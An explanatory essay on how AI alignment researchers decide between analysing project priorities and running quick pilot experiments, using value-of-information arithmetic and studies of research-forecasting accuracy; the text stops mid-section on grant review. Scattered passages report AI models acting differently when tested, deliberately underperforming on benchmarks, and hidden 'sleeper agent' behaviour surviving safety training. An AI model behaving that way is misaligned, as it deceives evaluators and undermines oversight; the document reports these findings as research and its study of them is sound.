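# When alignment researchers should analyse priorities and when they should run the experiment

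## The decision and the two ways to make it

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check whether the systems do. They have many more possible projects than they have time for. They can choose among them by reading, estimating and arguing, or by running a small experiment.

A typical case comes from MATS, a fellowship programme for people entering the field. In summer 2026 it gave each fellow twelve weeks, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. Suppose a fellow arrives with two ideas. In the probe project, the fellow would train a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity to detect when the model recognises that someone is testing it. In the training-data project, the fellow would test whether a model behaves better when its training text contains fewer stories about rogue AI. The fellow can spend the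 first four days, a fifteenth of the working time, either comparing the two ideas on paper or building a crude version of the probe.

### What the work costs

"Alignment" is a broad term. Britain's AI Security Institute also uses it to include keeping AI under human oversight and control (*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, 2026). The cost of alignment experiments varies by several orders of magnitude.

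Training a probe on a small model with publicly downloadable weights takes an afternoon. Ethan Perez, who works at the AI company Anthropic, says in a 2024 interview, *How I select alignment research projects*, that some of his tests take a couple of hours, or just a few messages to a model. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, takes more computing. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) studied how to stop a model from turning broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The study used about 1,000 GPU-hours (hours on a single graphics processor), not counting unreported preliminary runs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to study how text about AI in the training data affects a model's alignment. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000.

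At that study's price of $1.75 an hour, the fellow's $12,000 buys about 6,900 GPU-hours. That is enough to run the fine-tuning study almost seven times, but only a third of what it takes to train one model from scratch. The training-data project needs at least two such models to compare, so any pilot has to use a substitute, such as fine-tuning a small existing model on the two kinds of text. The full experiment might give a different result.

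Some alignment questions come with no experiment to run. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), poses one. ARC wants to explain mechanistically why neural networks behave as they do, which assumes that such explanations exist. To make this assumption precise, ARC considers reversible circuits, which turn a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits without losing information. A few of these circuits have an unusual property: no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. This would be an extraordinary coincidence if a circuit scrambled its inputs at random. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so the chance that none does is about e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 10, that is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has a structure that explains it, which a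 short string could describe and a fast algorithm could check, and that for 99% of random circuits no string would pass the check.

Nobody can settle the conjecture by training a model. If it is false, ARC may lose faith in its approach and move to another. The thinking here is the research itself, not a way of choosing which research to do. Theorists also have quick tests of a sort. For example, ARC gave up an early version of the conjecture partly because an algorithm could have satisfied it by trying the circuit on a few random inputs.

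### Four levels of choice

The fellow is choosing a project. Other people face the same dilemma over much larger and much smaller commitments.

| Level | Who usually decides | What the choice commits | How hard it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem area | Funders, heads of institutes, people choosing a career | Years of work, often millions in funding | Very hard: grants, jobs and expertise build up around it |
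| Agenda | Research directors and team leads | Months or years of a team's time | Hard: skills, code and hiring follow the agenda |
| Project | A researcher with a mentor or manager | Weeks to months for one or a few people | Moderate: stopping wastes the start-up work |
| Next experiment | The researcher at the keyboard | Hours to days | Easy |

Nearly all choices between problem areas are made by analysis. Effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, rank whole causes this way, and public funders do something similar. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets applicants to its grant fund two challenges: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. The fund also deliberately favoured areas that it thinks AI safety researchers underrate, according to UK AISI's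 *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*. UK AISI assessed more than 800 proposals, invited 101 full applications, sent those to expert reviewers and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and averaged roughly £450,000. Once a university has hired people on such a grant, the funder can hardly ask for the money back because a neighbouring field now looks better.

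A research agenda can occupy a whole team. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's internal activity into components that a person might understand. They write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they learned little from six months of early work about whether the method would do what they hoped, and they have since cut back on it. Paul Christiano made a similarly large decision in 2026 when he returned to run ARC. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the agenda about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals. If it fails, he sees a significant chance of finding that out within six to twelve months.

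A project looks like a smaller commitment than this, but it can grow. MATS fellows typically scope their projects with a mentor in the early weeks, and about three-quarters of fellows go on to an extension of six to twelve months. A choice made in week two can therefore shape more than a year of work. Choosing the next experiment commits a researcher to far less, at least when the experiment is quick. Perez treats a round that takes more than a day as a warning sign, because he can no longer start it in the evening and read the result in the morning. A month of set-up before the first result is another, though he allows that an exceptional idea may justify it.

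The harder a choice is to undo, the more thought it usually deserves beforehand, but a small experiment is sometimes the best source of information about a large choice. Google DeepMind's team changed its agenda after trying sparse autoencoders on concrete tasks, and doubts that it could have reached the same conclusion with any confidence otherwise.

### Desk analysis and pilots

Desk analysis means comparing options by reading, reasoning, estimating and discussion, without new experimental data. It takes little besides people's time, but the amount of time varies widely. Perez recommends a half-hour chat with any group that seems to be working on the same thing. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of who is working on what, took about two hours per entry. Early in his career, Perez would spend a month reading and thinking before he settled on a project. He now often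 writes a two-page document describing the problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run, and sends it to people whose judgement he respects. He finds that the most relevant comment at that stage is often that the project would not matter much even if it succeeded completely.

No experiment would have told him that. Desk analysis is good for finding out whether an answer would matter and whether somebody already has it. It is much weaker at predicting whether a method will work, and it reflects the assumptions of whoever does it. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* warns against research too concrete to apply to far more capable AI and research too abstract to connect with practice in time. It also acknowledges that people with different views of AI risk will disagree about which projects are too concrete and which are too abstract.

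A pilot is a small experiment that a researcher runs to learn whether a larger project is worth doing. It takes from an hour to perhaps a week, plus some computing, and it reduces uncertainty about facts, such as whether an effect exists, whether a technique works, or how long the full version would take. Sometimes it also helps the researcher find a question to study. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind points out in *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) that researchers often begin without knowing what to ask.

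One of Perez's pilots was enough for him to choose between two projects. As a sideline to his main project, he was collecting test questions to find out whether models express undesirable traits, such as a desire for power. Contractors wrote the questions, and each round took about a week. One weekend he tried having a language model write them instead. By the end of it he had hundreds of working tests, so he dropped the main project.

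On another occasion, a week of thinking worked just as well for the same group. They wanted to build a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it, but they did not know which flaw would be worth demonstrating. Perez says that experiments give almost no feedback on a question like that. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about it, which partly led to the "sleeper agents" study, in which they found that standard safety training sometimes fails to remove a hidden behaviour.

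Most projects raise both sorts of question, so analysis and pilots are often complements, with analysis used to choose the pilot. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* suggests imagining the possible results and asking whether any of them would change your mind. Suppose the MATS fellow is already 95% sure that a crude probe can distinguish blatant test questions from ordinary ones. Spending four days confirming this would teach the fellow almost nothing, whereas a trial on test questions that closely resemble real use could go either way. The fellow can work this out on paper in ten minutes by estimating what decision theory calls the value of information. Holden Karnofsky applies the same question to the whole field in *Important, actionable research questions*, asking which experimental results would give important updates about how hard alignment is likely to be.

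Pilot experiments also help with analysis. Perez found it hard to discuss in the abstract whether testing for "situational awareness" (here, whether a model knows that it is being trained or tested) was an important direction, because so much depended on the details. After a few quick experiments with a model, he had a specific result to ask people about. In such cases, he usually writes up a day's experiments and the motivation for them, shares the document, and uses the comments to decide whether to continue.

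### Which should come first

People disagree about whether to analyse priorities or run experiments first, and about how much time to give each. Those who would analyse first argue that if a few projects are worth many times the rest, choosing well matters more than working fast. A poor choice is worse when time is short, since there may be no chance to choose again. Google DeepMind's team puts enough probability on human-level AI within two to five years to favour work that would be useful in that time.

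Christiano's case for ARC is almost entirely analysis of this kind. He guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He also argues that methods of the same type would tend to fail together, so a backup of a different type deserves some effort even if that chance is only 10%. He estimates that ARC's work could cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These are one person's guesses, and halving two of them would make the project much less attractive, but a year of pilots on existing methods would not have produced the argument.

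People who would experiment first doubt that anyone can tell in advance which ideas will work. Google DeepMind's team had expertise and plenty of time to think, but still wrongly predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would hold up better on unfamiliar data. When researchers at Anthropic needed to stop the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from behaving differently when tested, the best tool was a simple adjustment to its internal activity, which they derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Perez has watched many junior researchers read about alignment for a month, find a strong critique of every idea, and decide that they need up to three months to work out what to do, though he notes that one fine-tuning run can take an hour. Nanda, in *My Research Process* (2025), calls this analysis paralysis, and adds that other researchers have the opposite problem and stay with a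 dead end too long.

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo gives another reason to distrust early ranking. He argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change before inventing them. His argument doesn't support quick pilots either, because a deep theory may have nothing to show after two weeks, the time in which Google DeepMind's team hopes to see signs of progress.

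One reader of the interview objected more bluntly to Perez's method, arguing that starting from what looks quick and what other people are talking about leads to mediocre projects that someone else would have done anyway. Perez answered that it depends on what the field lacks. He thinks some existing agendas are promising but lack people to carry them out, so fast work on them adds a lot. His method does not suit researchers who think the existing agendas are poor.

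He also expects a purely experimental start to work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor can vouch for the direction. The MATS fellow's choice therefore probably depends on whether a mentor can do that. If a good mentor already thinks that both results would be worth having, the main unknown is whether the ideas work, and the four days should go to the probe. If nobody has asked whether either result would matter, the two-page document comes first and should take about a day.

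## Estimating what an analysis or a test is worth

The fellow can roughly estimate what those four days are worth before spending them. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School showed how to do this in a 1961 book, and the engineer Ronald Howard developed the idea in a 1966 paper on what he called information value theory. Howard objected that the existing mathematical theory of information covered only probabilities. It measured how much a message reduced someone's uncertainty, but the value of that reduction depends on what the person stands to gain or lose.

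### How information improves a choice

Suppose a researcher has several possible projects, a, and does not know which of several states of the world, s, is the true one. P(s) is the researcher's probability for each state, and U(a, s) is what project a is worth in that state. If the researcher has to choose now, the best available project is worth

maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

If somebody revealed the true state first, the researcher could pick the best project for that state. The average improvement is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

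EVPI = Σₛ P(s) maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

Real tests are fallible. A test gives some result r, the researcher revises the probabilities by Bayes's rule, P(s | r) = P(r | s) P(s) / P(r), and then picks the project that looks best. Statisticians call the improvement from such a test the expected value of sample information, or EVSI:

EVSI = Σᵣ P(r) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | r) U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

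Neither quantity can be negative. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms goes through a short proof that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. The two halves of the EVSI formula contain the same numbers and differ only in whether the researcher picks the best project before or after averaging over the results. A researcher who picks after seeing the result can always take the project they would have taken without it, so on average they lose nothing. They gain nothing if the same project is best after every possible result, so information that cannot change the choice has no value for the decision.

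The proof assumes that the test is free and leaves the world as it was. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. The proof also assumes that people act on what they learn. A researcher who would continue a favourite project even after a bad pilot gains nothing from running the pilot.

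The same formula applies to desk analysis. The result holds even when a person makes no new observations and only thinks a subject through, as long as they regard the coming change of mind as learning. This requires their current probability to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold afterwards. Perez describes junior researchers who read for a month and find a strong critique of every idea, and they probably fail this condition. If they can predict that the month will leave them more pessimistic about everything, they should either be more pessimistic already or distrust the reading.

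### Two projects, a pilot and an analysis

Project A is worth 10 for certain. Project B is worth 40 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The units are arbitrary, and 10 might stand for one solid paper. B is worth 8 on average, so a researcher who has to choose now takes A.

With perfect information the researcher would take B one time in five and A the rest of the time, which is worth 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16. Perfect information is therefore worth 6. No study of B can be worth more than that to this choice, and most will be worth much less. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for funding trials of AI systems, uses EVPI only as an upper bound and asks for a separate estimate of what the particular experiment can reveal. Its example is a "shadow run", which shows a system's errors but not its benefits, and so has an EVSI of zero on the question of benefit. The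 run may still be worth funding for what it reveals about risk, but somebody has to state that reason.

Now suppose the researcher can choose between a pilot and a desk analysis. The pilot is right 80% of the time, both when B would succeed and when it would fail, and the desk analysis is right 60% of the time. The table covers 100 researchers who each face this choice with a different project B.

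| | Perfect information | Pilot (80% right) | Desk analysis (60% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B, and it succeeds | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Take B, and it fails | 0 | 16 | 32 |
| Take A, though B would have succeeded | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Take A, and B would have failed | 80 | 64 | 48 |
| Average value of the project taken | 16 | 13.2 | 10.4 |
| Gain over taking A at once | 6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Of the 32 researchers who get a positive pilot, 16 have a project that will succeed. B is then worth 20 on average, so they switch to it. Half of them end up with nothing, although switching was the right decision. For the 68 with a negative pilot, B has only a 6% chance of success and is worth 2.4, so they stay with A. The desk analysis changes B's estimated value much less. A favourable verdict raises B's chance of success from 20% to 27%, which makes it worth 10.9, hardly more than A.

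For these two projects, an inquiry that is right with probability q is worth 14q − 8, or zero if that is negative. An inquiry that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, because even a favourable result leaves A ahead. Raising q from 60% to 80% multiplies the value by eight. The 60% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on how accurately researchers can judge projects in advance.

*The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) shows how badly intuition can misjudge the value of an imperfect test. In its example, an oil company can drill a well or walk away. The company values the well at $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Perfect information about the well is worth about $4 million to a company that is indifferent to risk. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results have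 a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. Bickel's formulas put the survey's value at about $0.8 million for a company indifferent to risk and about $1.3 million for the more cautious company in the example, so neither should buy it. A company that compared the survey's cost with the value of perfect information would wrongly buy it, and one that assumed the survey was worth half as much as perfect information would overvalue it at $2 million. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.625 would increase the survey's value to the risk-indifferent company by 80%.

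A researcher also cannot add up the values of separate inquiries. Suppose the researcher does both the desk analysis and the pilot, and their errors are unrelated. If the analysis is unfavourable but the pilot is positive, B has a 40% chance, worth 16, so the researcher chooses B. If the analysis is favourable but the pilot is negative, B has a 9% chance, worth 3.4, so the researcher chooses A. The choice follows the pilot whatever the analysis finds, so the analysis, worth 0.4 on its own, adds nothing if the researcher is going to run the pilot.

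### What delay costs

The estimates so far leave out the time and money each inquiry takes. In a fellowship with a fixed end date, every week of inquiry leaves one week less for the project, and the value lost to this delay often exceeds the money spent. If the 10 units from project A accrue evenly over twelve weeks, each week is worth about 0.83 units, so a two-day pilot gives up about 0.3 units and a two-week analysis about 1.7. After subtracting these losses, the pilot gains 2.9 units and the analysis loses 1.3. A researcher who could not run the pilot should therefore start on A at once, without doing the analysis.

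Valuing every week of delay at A's rate slightly overstates the worth of both inquiries, because delay also reduces B's value when the researcher ends up choosing B. If each project's value falls in proportion to the time left, the pilot gains 2.8 and the analysis still loses 1.3. Real projects lose value less evenly. A project that needs eleven of the twelve weeks loses nothing to a two-day pilot, while one that needs all twelve may lose its main result. A test that runs overnight causes almost no delay, and some of the code from a successful pilot usually goes into the project.

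Changing how long each option takes can reverse the result. Suppose the pilot takes six weeks, perhaps because someone has to train a model first, and the desk analysis takes one day but is still right 60% of the time. The pilot now takes time worth 5, for a net loss of 1.8. The analysis takes time worth about 0.17, for a net gain of 0.2. The analysis is now the better option, though only slightly better than doing neither.

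The original two-week analysis can also be worth doing if more people use it. Suppose ten teams will each soon face a choice like this one, and a single question bears on all ten risky projects. One analyst works on the question for two weeks while the teams finish other work. The analyst's two weeks are still worth 1.7, but the answer is worth 0.4 to each team, or 4 in all, a gain of 2.3. If the teams stopped work to wait for the answer, they would lose nearly 17. Teams that could each run the two-day pilot would gain nothing from the analysis, for the reason given above, so it is worth doing only where pilots are slow or impossible. A mistake in the analysis would also mislead all ten teams.

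Health economists do the same multiplication on a larger scale. *Value of Information Analysis Applied to the Economic Evaluation of Interventions* compares programmes for young offenders by simulating their costs and benefits 10,000 times. For each simulation, it measures how much better the best programme in that simulation did than the programme that was best on average. The mean difference, €46,000 per adolescent, is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). For all 3,820 eligible adolescents, this comes to €176 million.

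### When to inquire and when to start

The resulting rule is to estimate the benefit of each inquiry, subtract the value of the time and resources it would use, and do the one with the higher net benefit, or neither if neither has a positive net benefit. The rule doesn't favour pilots or analysis by default.

Higher stakes favour more inquiry unless delay is its only downside. If both projects were worth ten times as much, the inquiry would gain ten times as much, but each week of delay would also lose ten times as much. The length of the commitment does change the answer. If A's 10 units are spread over a two-year agenda, two weeks of delay lose only 0.2 units, so the desk analysis that wasn't worth doing for a fellow is worth doing for a research director. With these numbers, the analysis breaks even for commitments of about a year.

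Reversibility can matter even more than accuracy. Suppose two weeks of real work on B would show for certain whether it will succeed, and the researcher could then return to A with ten weeks left. Starting on B is now worth 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 8.3, or 14.7. The pilot is now worthless, because B would be the better place to start even after a negative result, by 10.2 to 10. A researcher who can easily back out should usually just begin, but one about to hire three people for a project should find out more first.

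### A ten-minute estimate

Researchers choosing between two projects can estimate the value of an inquiry without writing out the formulas. It is roughly the chance that the inquiry changes their choice, times the average improvement when it does, minus the value of the time and resources it uses.

1. Write down the project you would pick if you had to choose now.
2. Write down a result that would make you switch. If you can't think of one, skip the inquiry, unless you have another reason for it.
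3. Guess how likely that result is. Include false alarms.
4. Guess how much better the new choice would be, on average, once you had seen that result. Allow for the false alarms here too.
5. Multiply the two guesses and subtract the value of the time and money.

For the pilot, this gives 0.32 × 10 − 0.3, or 2.9, the same answer as before. For the two-week analysis, it gives 0.44 × 0.9 − 1.7, or −1.3. The guesses may be off by a factor of two, so it helps to redo the sum with each one halved or doubled. The pilot's result stays slightly above zero even if the researcher halves both guesses and doubles the 0.3 being subtracted. The analysis stays just below zero even if both of its guesses are doubled. If the sign keeps changing, the arithmetic can't separate the options, and the researcher can choose the one that uses fewer resources.

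The researcher made up the 20%, but can work out how much that matters with a few lines of arithmetic.

| Chance that B succeeds | Perfect information | Pilot | Desk analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 20% | 6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 60% | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The two-day pilot is worth the time it takes for any chance between about 9% and 55%, so the researcher does not need to know whether 20% is right. For a single fellow, the two-week analysis is not worth the time at any chance. Both inquiries are worth most at 25%, where A and B look equally good, and Bickel reports the same pattern for a wider class of two-option problems. People who are torn between two projects therefore have the most to gain from a test, unless the projects differ little in value whatever the test shows, in which case choosing at random would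 work as well.

The payoffs are made up too, and they are harder to check. Researchers can compare their probabilities with how often similar projects worked, but nobody has a record of how much each past alignment project reduced the risk from AI. The method is most trustworthy when the two projects aim at the same goal, because then only their relative value matters.

### Using a risk model to choose experiments

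Some people who estimate the risks from AI now use their risk models to decide what to measure next. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks a risk such as AI-assisted cybercrime into four factors: how many actors attempt an attack, how often each one tries, how likely each step of the attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. For each factor, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They do this for several levels of AI ability, judged by the hardest benchmark task a model can solve. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from these ranges to produce a distribution of possible annual damage.

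Murray and colleagues suggest two ways to find the experiments worth running. One is a sensitivity analysis, which shows which factor's uncertainty most raises the upper estimate of the risk. The other is to use the experts' answers to see which of their disagreements most affects the result. Suppose the experts put one step's chance of success between 40% and 60%, but the number of attempts per actor between 5 and 500 a year. Measuring the step's success rate can change the estimate by a factor of 1.5 at most, while counting attempts could change it a hundredfold. The team expects quantities with no fixed upper limit to deserve attention first, since a probability can't go above 1. It already saves effort similarly by not asking experts how much AI would help with attack steps that succeed more than 85% of the time without it, because even a perfect AI could raise the success rate of such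 a step by less than a fifth.

Murray and colleagues use "value of information" more loosely than Raiffa and Schlaifer. They look for experiments that would most change the uncertainty about a risk, but even a large uncertainty may not affect anyone's decision. Suppose a company would withhold a model only if expected damage exceeded $1 billion a year. An experiment that could move the estimate from $950 million to $1.05 billion might change the company's decision, but one that could move it from $100 million to $900 million would not.

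Medical researchers often explicitly link an analysis to the decision it informs. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money* assesses whether clinics in sub-Saharan Africa should have someone watch HIV patients take their drugs. Better information about what the scheme costs was worth $1.7 million, and better information about its effectiveness was worth half as much. The other groups of inputs, including the cost of treatment, were also uncertain, but better information about them was worth nothing. A risk model could support the same calculation once somebody specified the decision and the threshold.

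The modelling is itself desk analysis, and one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the team also tried a language model playing five cybersecurity specialists. Its estimates from two similar benchmarks agreed to within 3.6 percentage points, which shows that it is consistent but not that it is right. The method also depends on benchmark scores, which may understate a model's ability if testers fail to bring it out fully or the model deliberately underperforms. Murray and colleagues expect that the possibility of deliberate underperformance, once included, would outweigh every other factor, because it would bias all the risk models in the same direction. This implies that experiments on whether models hide their abilities should be a high priority. So far they have tested the method in depth only on cyber offence, although they think it would carry over to loss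 of control.

### What the estimate leaves out

All these calculations assume that someone has listed the options and the possible states of the world. In *Value of information four examples*, a graduate student in operations research writes that when choosing a career, it is probably harder to work out what the options are than to pick one. The same is often true of research. When Perez tried having a language model write test questions over a weekend, the result pointed to a better project than the one he was working on. To add this to the example, suppose there is a 5% chance that building the pilot turns up a third project worth 40. That adds about 1.3, more than three times the value of the desk analysis. The 5% is also made up, but leaving the possibility out amounts to setting it at zero, which is probably a worse guess. A week of thinking can turn up new projects too, as it did for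 Perez's colleague Hubinger.

The estimate also counts only the present choice, although people use what they learn from a pilot in later ones. *JANUS* (2026), an AI system for long research projects, scores each proposed experiment on three criteria: how much it is expected to improve the best result so far, how far the outcome would clarify what to pursue next, and whether it would open up further research. A human researcher can account for later uses by asking who else would use the result. If one other fellow faces the same choice, the pilot's value doubles, provided the result is written up and the fellow reads it. This consideration is easy to abuse, because almost any experiment might help somebody someday, so the researcher should be able to name the later choice that the result would inform.

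### Analysing whether to analyse

The ten-minute estimate is also an analysis, so somebody could ask whether it is worth ten minutes. *Why Bounded Rationality?* (Conlisk, 1996) calls the original decision P, and the problem of how much thought to give it F(P). Solving F(P) also takes thought, which creates a third problem, and so on without end. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book laid much of the groundwork for modern decision theory, suspected that any attempt to treat calculation as another act to decide on would lead to this regress. The economist Leif Johansen concluded that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds".

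Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, resolves the regress mathematically by continuing it beyond every finite level. The result is a model of all the options a person perceives, including every way of refining those perceptions, and in that model the person simply takes the option that seems best. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, objects that such models have less and less to do with the problems people face, because each further level takes more thought and soon adds little. Others have proposed accepting a good-enough answer at some level, but Thorstad replies that it takes thought to settle what is good enough. Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. A person can decide whether to take B, or whether a pilot is a sensible way to find out, without first solving the whole series. At the higher levels, the right answer may be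 to do nothing.

Conlisk's advice to economists is also good for researchers: model only the decision problem, P, and the problem of how much to deliberate about it, F(P). A forty-hour week is worth 0.83, so ten minutes are worth about 0.0035. Choosing the two-week analysis over the two-day pilot by mistake would lose 4.1, so a ten-minute estimate is worth making if it has a one in a thousand chance of preventing that mistake. A full week spent on the same question would need a one in five chance.

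## How well researchers predict which projects will succeed

The 60% accuracy of the desk analysis of projects A and B was an assumption. Nobody seems to have measured how often alignment researchers correctly predict which of their own projects will succeed. The closest evidence comes from tests of whether alignment researchers agree about proposals, whether machine-learning researchers can tell which of two methods works better, and whether the grants that reviewers rate highest produce more.

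### Agreement among alignment researchers

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, wanted to know whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, so they first studied whether people can. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety read 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. They scored the proposals from 1 to 5, as if choosing projects for two fellows to carry out in four months, and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences only with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion.

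| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the researchers' initial agreement was barely above chance. Discussion alone did not increase it. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgements that researchers held with strong confidence after talking, which were fewer than one in five. The 68% is based on only about 60 comparisons, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-50s to 80%.

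Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 of the disagreements by cause. In about a third, someone misread the proposal, both people found it confusing, or one did not know about earlier work. A conversation can fix these problems with little effort. Averaging the partners' original scores did not help. For the strongly confident judgements, agreement with outsiders was 57% with averaging and 59% without. A pilot might settle another 23% of cases, in which the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. It would not settle the 21% in which they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.

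To build a benchmark for models, the team kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They then randomly dropped some pairs so that no proposal appeared more than ten times. On the remaining 92 pairs, other researchers agreed with the first researcher 77% of the time. Dropping a different random set of pairs would have given a figure between 70% and 82%, and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 verdicts. The 77% comes from unusually clear comparisons, so it is a poor guide to how well anyone can choose between two projects that both look good.

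The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' verdict on 60% of the pairs, plus or minus ten percentage points. Most of the other models performed close to chance. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its research question, despite instructions to disregard this. On the 74 pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. A reader of the forum post on *TASTE* objected that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss their judgements. A team member agreed that a fairer comparison would be with pairs of researchers after a discussion.

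All 135 proposals came from one system, built on the model Claude Opus 4.6, which had already discarded most of its ideas. The researchers were comparing proposals of similar style and quality, and nearly three-quarters of their scores were 2 or 3. They might agree more about a more varied set. They also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Real selection meetings have some of the same problems. In December 2025 the team entered two proposals written by an earlier system in the first round of selection for Anthropic's fellowship, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74.

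Low agreement is compatible with some insight. Suppose two researchers each judge 60% of pairs correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They would both be right on 36% of pairs and both wrong on 16%, so they would agree on 52%, almost what Baig and colleagues found before discussion. By the same arithmetic, 68% agreement would fit an accuracy of 80%. But agreement can also come from shared mistakes. All ten researchers came from two organisations, MATS and the research centre Constellation, and people who learned the field in the same places can make the same errors. Measuring their accuracy would require carrying out the projects.

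### Predicting the result of an experiment

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas already tested in conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training, and asked which had scored better on most of the paper's benchmarks. For 45 of these pairs, they recruited 25 natural language processing researchers, five for each of five topics, including alignment. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair. A majority of the topic's five experts picked the winner for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%).

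With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 15 points. The experts may have had some skill, but these results don't show it. Wen and colleagues also report 60% for the best expert on each topic, but they picked the best experts using the same 45 answers. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the highest score among them would average about 69%.

The team trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool to search for papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%) and 77% of the full test set of 1,585, which suggests that the 45 were harder than average. It may have done better than the experts because it was trained on thousands of results. Unlike the trained model, the experts often favoured a mathematically complex idea that didn't work.

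The model also got 21 of 33 unpublished pairs right. Those pairs came from work by Chenglei Si and colleagues, in which researchers carried out ideas written by experts and by a language model, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Si and colleagues also wrote a 2025 paper on what they call the "ideation–execution gap". *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) cites that paper among evidence that machine-generated ideas often bring no real improvement when tried. An idea can look novel and well argued and still fail, and testing it takes hundreds of times longer than giving an opinion on it.

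Mule and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 10,600 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It predicted the better idea in 77.1% of test pairs, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. They showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. Guessing afresh each time would therefore score 25%, and picking one idea at random and sticking to it would score 50%.

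The small model's accuracy was about 85% when the two ideas were far apart in performance and 71% when they were close. Its training and test ideas also came from the same leaderboards and years. On newer results from other fields, such as speech synthesis, its accuracy fell to 46%, no better than GPT-5's. Other versions that Mule and colleagues trained to reason before answering reached 49% at best. Such scores are hard to distinguish from consistent guessing. Mule and colleagues did not test people for comparison. Nobody has trained such a predictor on alignment projects, which often have no leaderboard.

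Models do far better when they can run experiments as they go. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems. Each participant proposed experiments, read the results and proposed more, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing than the best expert attempt to reach the same results (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't contradict the poor results of slightly older models on TASTE, because a model or a person can be good at finding out what works and still be bad at judging in advance what is worth trying. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems themselves, deliberately picked tasks with quick feedback, and scored real outcomes rather than opinions.

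### Lessons from grant review

Science funders have much longer records of expert judgement. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications using the review procedure of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

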